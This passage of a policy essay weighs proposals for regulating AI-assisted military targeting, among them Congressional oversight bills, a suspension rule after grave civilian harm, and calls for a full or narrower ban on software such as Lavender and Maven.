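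The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would extend oversight to decision-support software used in planning strikes. A rule limited to autonomous weapons could miss both Lavender and Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating targeting software itself as a weapon system.

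Congress had not settled the matter by October 22, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include such rules. In June, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

Existing standards are so loosely worded that an officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing a name could claim to meet any of them. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," Britain "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care," according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

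Countries and advocacy groups informally discussed military AI at the United Nations in Geneva in June 2026, but they did not negotiate binding rules, according to Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026). PBS reports that the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross have renewed their call for rules on autonomous weapons, but not for a blanket ban. Such rules would cover programs like Lavender only if countries defined autonomous weapons broadly enough.

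### A pause after grave harm

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should force the military to suspend the AI system in comparable missions, let independent reviewers examine the data and approvals, and explain the system's role publicly. Software companies sometimes follow a similar rule when their service has failed too often, and stop releasing new features until they have fixed the cause.

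A pause would stop a force from repeating an error while investigators looked for its cause. After Minab, the United States kept using the same databases for its strikes for weeks. But Maven supported nearly all of the 13,500 American strikes on Iran, so a broad suspension could have halted most of the campaign. Officers might also have gone back to older methods that used the same outdated labels. An enemy could try to trigger a pause by exaggerating civilian deaths or placing civilians near a target.

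Hudson's limit to "comparable missions" partly addresses this. After Minab, commanders could have suspended strikes on buildings whose labels nobody had recently checked, while still attacking missile launchers they could see. The rule would have applied to the part of the process that had probably failed, whether or not that part was AI.

### The call for a ban

Other critics think such repairs would not solve the problem. In Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, 137 organizations and 165 individuals, including employees of Google and OpenAI, call on governments to stop using AI in targeting and on companies to stop supplying it for that purpose. They argue that "no technical or procedural fixes" can currently prevent the harm, because AI increases the speed and scale of killing until human review becomes a formality.

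One objection is that a ban would leave human criteria in place. Without any scoring software, people chose the targets of the signature strikes, misjudged the convoy in Uruzgan and put the Chinese embassy on a target list. A broad ban might also remove tools that could spot a child in a courtyard.

Supporters of a ban can reply that building cases by hand is slow, so a ban would limit the number of strikes even if it didn't make any single strike more accurate. This reply is strong when commanders knowingly accept a high error rate or many civilian deaths, because audits and expiry dates do little to restrain a commander willing to ignore them.

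A narrower ban, covering only software that scores people as likely fighters, would still allow tools that detect vehicles or compare satellite images. It would have to define scoring carefully, because an army could keep a banned program by describing it as a database, which is what the IDF already calls Lavender.
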